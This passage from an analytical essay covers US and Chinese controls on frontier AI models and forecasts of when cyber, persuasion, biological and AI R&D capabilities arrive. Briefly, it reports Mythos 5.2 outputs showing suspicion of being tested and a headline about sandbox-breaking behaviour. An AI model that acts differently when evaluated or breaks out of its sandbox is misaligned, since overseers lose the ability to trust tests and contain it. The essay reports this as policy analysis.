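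The framework doesn't cover open-weight models, even though the government can't recall them once they are released. This suggests that preventing misuse isn't the government's only aim. CNBC reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, took this as a reason not to burden American companies, since the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". If he is right that the gap is small, restricting closed American models delays attackers by months at best. Officials may have decided that it's worth giving defenders a few months to patch their systems, or they may not want a fight over open models.

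### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) gives the main entries. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

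- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so no current model would meet that condition. Four recent Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters, but a developer could stay just below that number. The ranking condition is the broadest, because a top-ten place for efficiency or number of users might be enough, and the draft doesn't say whose rankings count.

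A ranking is a good way to measure a model's lead over competitors but a strange way to measure its danger. A model that can help someone attack a power grid can still do so after ten better models have come out, yet by then it might no longer need a licence on the basis of its rank.

Similarly, the rules on online use would let foreigners keep using a restricted model over the internet, but a Chinese company would need a licence to install it on computers abroad. Customers would get the model's abilities without the technology behind them. The American directive in June did almost the reverse, since Anthropic was already keeping the weights to itself and the government objected to foreigners using the models at all.

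The cyber entries look more like protection against attacks. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exports of AI that helps find vulnerabilities would need only a licence. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) links this lighter restriction to the technology's use in defence as well as attack.

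The draft would similarly ban exports of high-performance AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by planning and using software tools) used in the same sensitive settings. It would also require licences for technology that lets agents plan, use tools or work together above set performance levels. None of the AI entries concerns biological weapons, but a separate entry would ban exports of laboratory techniques for making pathogens more dangerous.

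Technology that is already public is exempt, so a company that publishes its weights before the rules take effect could avoid the licence. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish quickly. The ministries have also suggested automatic authorization for open-source releases, which would leave the open-weight business mostly intact.

China does not appear to have finalized the list. The comment period closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated it as a proposal. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October.

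### The harms that governments name

California and the European Union have both adopted documents that describe AI harms but don't restrict any particular model. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice, also from 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The table compares the harms in these documents with those in the executive orders and the Chinese draft.

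| Document | CBRN weapons | Cyber attacks | Escaping human control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Order 14110 (revoked) | Yes, help to non-experts | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, expert-level help | Yes, without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US Order 14409 | No | Yes | No | No |
| China's draft catalogue, AI entries | No | Yes | No | No |

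For the US orders, the table lists the capabilities that determine which models the orders cover. Cyber attacks are the only harm in every row. Governments seem willing to name a wide range of harms when the consequence is paperwork, but fewer when officials might hold a model back. Timing could also explain this, since the two documents that name fewer harms date from 2026, when the news focused on cyber capabilities.

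Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Congress has not created such a process, though the Congressional Research Service mentions a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would outline security testing for frontier models.

### Misuse, rivalry or leverage?

Fear of misuse explains much of what the US government did in June. A reported jailbreak came just before the directive, the order was about cyber attacks, and defenders got Mythos back first. But Lutnick's stated fear was about foreign military intelligence, which involves both misuse and rivalry. If a Chinese agency used Mythos to break into American networks, officials would worry about both the damage and the advantage China had gained.

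The aim of keeping a lead better explains the 2025 weights rule and China's entries on large models, since neither depends on a model being able to do anything harmful. Chinese officials describe their revision of the catalogue as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say it would prevent core technologies from leaving the country. ChinaTalk notes that the catalogue has lately listed technologies, such as rare earth processing, where Chinese dominance gives Beijing leverage over other countries.

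Some evidence suggests that Washington wanted leverage over the companies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when Lutnick let Mythos return, he reserved the right to change the licence terms and the list of approved users "at any time". Before he lifted the controls, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Altman objected to the government "picking the customers".

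The government certainly gained leverage, but it is much less clear whether that was its aim. The promises don't prove much about motive, because an official who cared only about security might have asked for the same ones. It would help to know whether the controls ended because Anthropic had fixed a flaw or because it had made concessions, but the government has not disclosed the risks that the two sides were working on.

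### Does any of this amount to sole control?

Governments probably haven't tried to keep dangerous AI capabilities for themselves. In June the US government was content for Anthropic to hold Mythos and supply it only to vetted defenders. China's draft rules would keep some technology inside the country, but private Chinese companies would still own it and sell access to it abroad.

The American 30-day review comes closest to a government keeping a capability for itself. Officials could use a new model for up to a month before any outside partner had it, while the developer limited its own employees' access. But the arrangement is voluntary and temporary, and officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. A government that wanted a capability for itself would ask for the model much earlier and wouldn't plan to share it with partners afterwards.

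The public record is weak evidence about whether governments seek sole control of AI capabilities. A government that had reserved a capability for itself would have good reason to keep that secret, perhaps through a classified contract. AI R&D automation, the capability a government would most plausibly want to reserve, may also not yet be advanced enough for officials to try to reserve it.

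## When do these capabilities arrive?

Karnofsky's sketch gives no dates beyond "relatively soon", and he admits that he can't predict the timing with any precision. He makes a weaker claim about the order in which capabilities will arrive. He left some off his list because a capability on it would probably give warning of them. For example, AI that can do AI research stands in for AI that can do research in many other fields.

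Since he wrote, companies have announced that their models crossed several published thresholds, and some forecasts have come due.

### Two arrival dates

A capability first exists when one laboratory has a model with it. That date matters most for sole control, because from then on a government could take over the model or a rival could steal it. For wide availability, the important date is when somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same capability. If a capability first exists at time t and open-weight models trail by L, a government that wants to keep it from the public has until t + L to act.

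The lag seems to be short. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a 2025 LessWrong post, put it at a few months. CNBC's July report on how close Kimi K3 had come to its rivals also suggests a short lag. But a model can match its rivals overall and still be worse at biology or hacking, so the general lag is only a rough guide to the lag in those areas.

Lags measured from public release dates also understate how long a laboratory has a capability to itself, because it can finish training a model before releasing it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased in early November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi identifies Mythos 5.2, which came out later that month, as a variant of one of them.

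### Cyber attacks and persuasion

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, about seven months after it had first treated a model as High.

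A Critical model became cheap less than two months later. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI was selling Terra to ordinary subscribers and developers at half the price of its predecessor. Terra keeps the protections that OpenAI built for Astra, which are supposed to keep the public from using the model's most dangerous abilities for as long as they hold.

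AI models probably crossed Karnofsky's narrower cyber tripwire, a dramatic speed-up in finding valuable software flaws, some months ago. In November, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers a model called GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI's researchers also used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. These are a company's claims about its own product, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun releasing fixes, so at least some of the Firefox flaws were real.

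A Mozilla engineer found that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results in searches for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

It is much less clear whether AI can make a mid-level state as capable as the best intelligence services. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 can't conduct cyber operations "completely and autonomously", according to thezvi. This is consistent with OpenAI's rating of Astra, because a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level without running a whole operation.

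Developers make nearly all these judgements themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and another outside group tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, but Anthropic decided what the results meant. The tests may also be getting less reliable. Help Net Security notes that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the two 5.2 models' outputs than in those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic admits that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

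Persuasion has no such official date, since OpenAI stopped rating models for it in 2025. But *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Karnofsky's tripwire is based on results per dollar, and AI is presumably cheaper than a canvasser, so models may already have crossed it. They may not do as well in elections, because they would first need to find an audience.

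### Biological weapons: the written test and the laboratory

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, again as a precaution. When it released GPT-5 the following month, it still had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. That spring, Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's own lower weapons threshold.

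A randomized trial from the same period suggests that the precaution came before the capability, at least for complete novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran with 153 participants. Everyone got laboratory materials, minimal instructions and eight weeks. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use several AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

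The participants attempted three core laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is only about four people in one group and five in the other, so while the trial is evidence against a large benefit from AI, it can't rule out a modest one.

The study is limited mainly because it tested novices and because AI companies have since released much stronger models. OpenAI's High level concerns people with a basic technical background, who might get more out of good advice than novices would.

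Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would succeed, five times the true figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, did best, with a median of 16%.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters when AI would reach various capabilities related to biological risk. Most of the experts expected them between 2030 and 2040. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

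AI's lead on tests like this has since grown. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares models on a related test about human pathogens, where a score of 31% beats the median expert. Every model scored at least 48%.

So forecasters expected AI to acquire this knowledge at least five years later than it did, and they greatly overestimated what novices could do with it at a laboratory bench. The likeliest explanation is that hands-on skill is hard to learn from text, even good text. This is some reason to doubt any predicted date for novice-made weapons that is based on written tests. It offers little reassurance about 2027, though, because nobody has published a repeat of the trial with current models. After learning the results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected a success rate of only 11% with AI even in 2030. They may be right, but it is also easy to read too much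 into one small trial of old models.

### Has anyone reached the higher biological threshold?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say no. On 30 October OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organizations, and rated it High but not Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same weights as Astra but differs in what it will answer and who may use it. GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% on a test of risky biological knowledge and Astra got 63.3%, largely because GPT-Rosalind-6 refused fewer questions. Refusals can therefore lower a model's raw score and make it look less capable than it is. OpenAI tries to correct for this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as a right answer.

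Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons. thezvi quotes results from the company's tests, in which teams of experts used the model on demanding research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for a model Anthropic released in September. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The time saved is growing quickly, but the model's scientific judgement is still poor. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains, fairly, that the company doesn't explain what result would have changed it.

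Few forecasts exist for when AI will be able to substantially help experts develop new biological threats. The LessWrong post gives a median date of late 2026. This is one person's estimate, and the post stresses its uncertainty, but it explains the reasoning clearly enough for readers to check.

### Working an extrapolation

The LessWrong post's forecast relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon had been doubling about every four months, so two more doublings would bring it to roughly 8 hours by April 2026. Horizons for 80% success had usually been about a quarter as long, so reaching 8 hours at that rate would take another two doublings, until December 2026. The forecast then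 assumes that a model this reliable could give experts advanced help with biology.

The same method with newer figures shows how fragile such dates are. The formula is:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the best 80% horizon is 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and doubles every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimates. It would then reach 8 hours in 4.2 × log₂(8 ÷ 1.5) months, or about 10 months, in late February 2027. If a new model is found on 8 May to have a horizon of 3.1 hours, the wait becomes 4.2 × log₂(8 ÷ 3.1) months, or a little under 6 months, and the date moves to about the end of October 2026.

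One model moved the forecast by about four months because it roughly doubled the best horizon, which doubles every 4.2 months on this trend. That doesn't necessarily mean the trend changed. The formula uses a smooth curve, but progress jumps when a company releases a model, so a forecast made just before a big release will look too slow and one made just after may look too fast. The forecast seems to need a margin of error of at least four months either way, plus more for uncertainty about the doubling time.

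The larger problem is that the horizon measures software tasks, usually with clear instructions and a clear way to tell whether the model succeeded. Developing a weapon also involves physical work, slow experiments and judgement about which ideas are good. If the second calculation is right, models could complete 8-hour tasks fairly reliably by the end of October, but OpenAI and Anthropic still put their newest models below their higher biological thresholds around then. Either the trend slowed or 8-hour software tasks were the wrong proxy for dangerous biological capabilities. I think the second explanation is more likely, but no public evidence settles it.

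### AI R&D

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's own threshold for this speedup is a doubling. On Anthropic's main index of model capabilities, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

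That estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster (post reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

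Anthropic's position changed within days. In its documentation for Mythos 5.2, the company estimated a speed-up of 1.88 times but concluded that the model was not doubling its progress. thezvi objected that 32 of the 100 versions of the calculation gave 2 or more, so Anthropic could hardly rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies when the company observes "or expects" the acceleration, and Anthropic now expected it from future models.

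The official crossing therefore dates from November 2026, but it is based on a forecast, and the real crossing may have come earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already passed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

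However, METR thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate Anthropic's R&D. Staff who used the company's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet progress only about doubled. Part of the gap is probably because staff exaggerated, and part is because faster coding doesn't shorten other steps, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

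The answer changes again under the definition in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). It counts AI as automating most of a laboratory's research and engineering once giving up AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. If Anthropic staff's estimates are even roughly right, the company is past that point. The paper's higher threshold requires AI agents that could improve themselves to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little computing power and only a handful of people helping. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never reach this threshold.

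The clearest date for full automation is OpenAI's target of building an AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is not an impartial forecast, since ambitious targets attract investors and staff. But recent independent forecasts have tended to be too slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. thezvi also calculates that METR's finding is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people considered wildly aggressive when it came out. A naive extrapolation, by thezvi's calculation, puts full automation less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that no bottleneck appears and that an estimate somewhere between 1.1 and 2.9 is close to 2.

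Developers can also change the dates on purpose. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. A six-week delay is small compared with the uncertainty in any of these forecasts, but a longer or industry-wide pause would not be.

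Governments may have less time than even the later dates suggest. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most of the safety practices AI developers need would take more than two years to prepare. As of December 2026, OpenAI's target is 15 months away.
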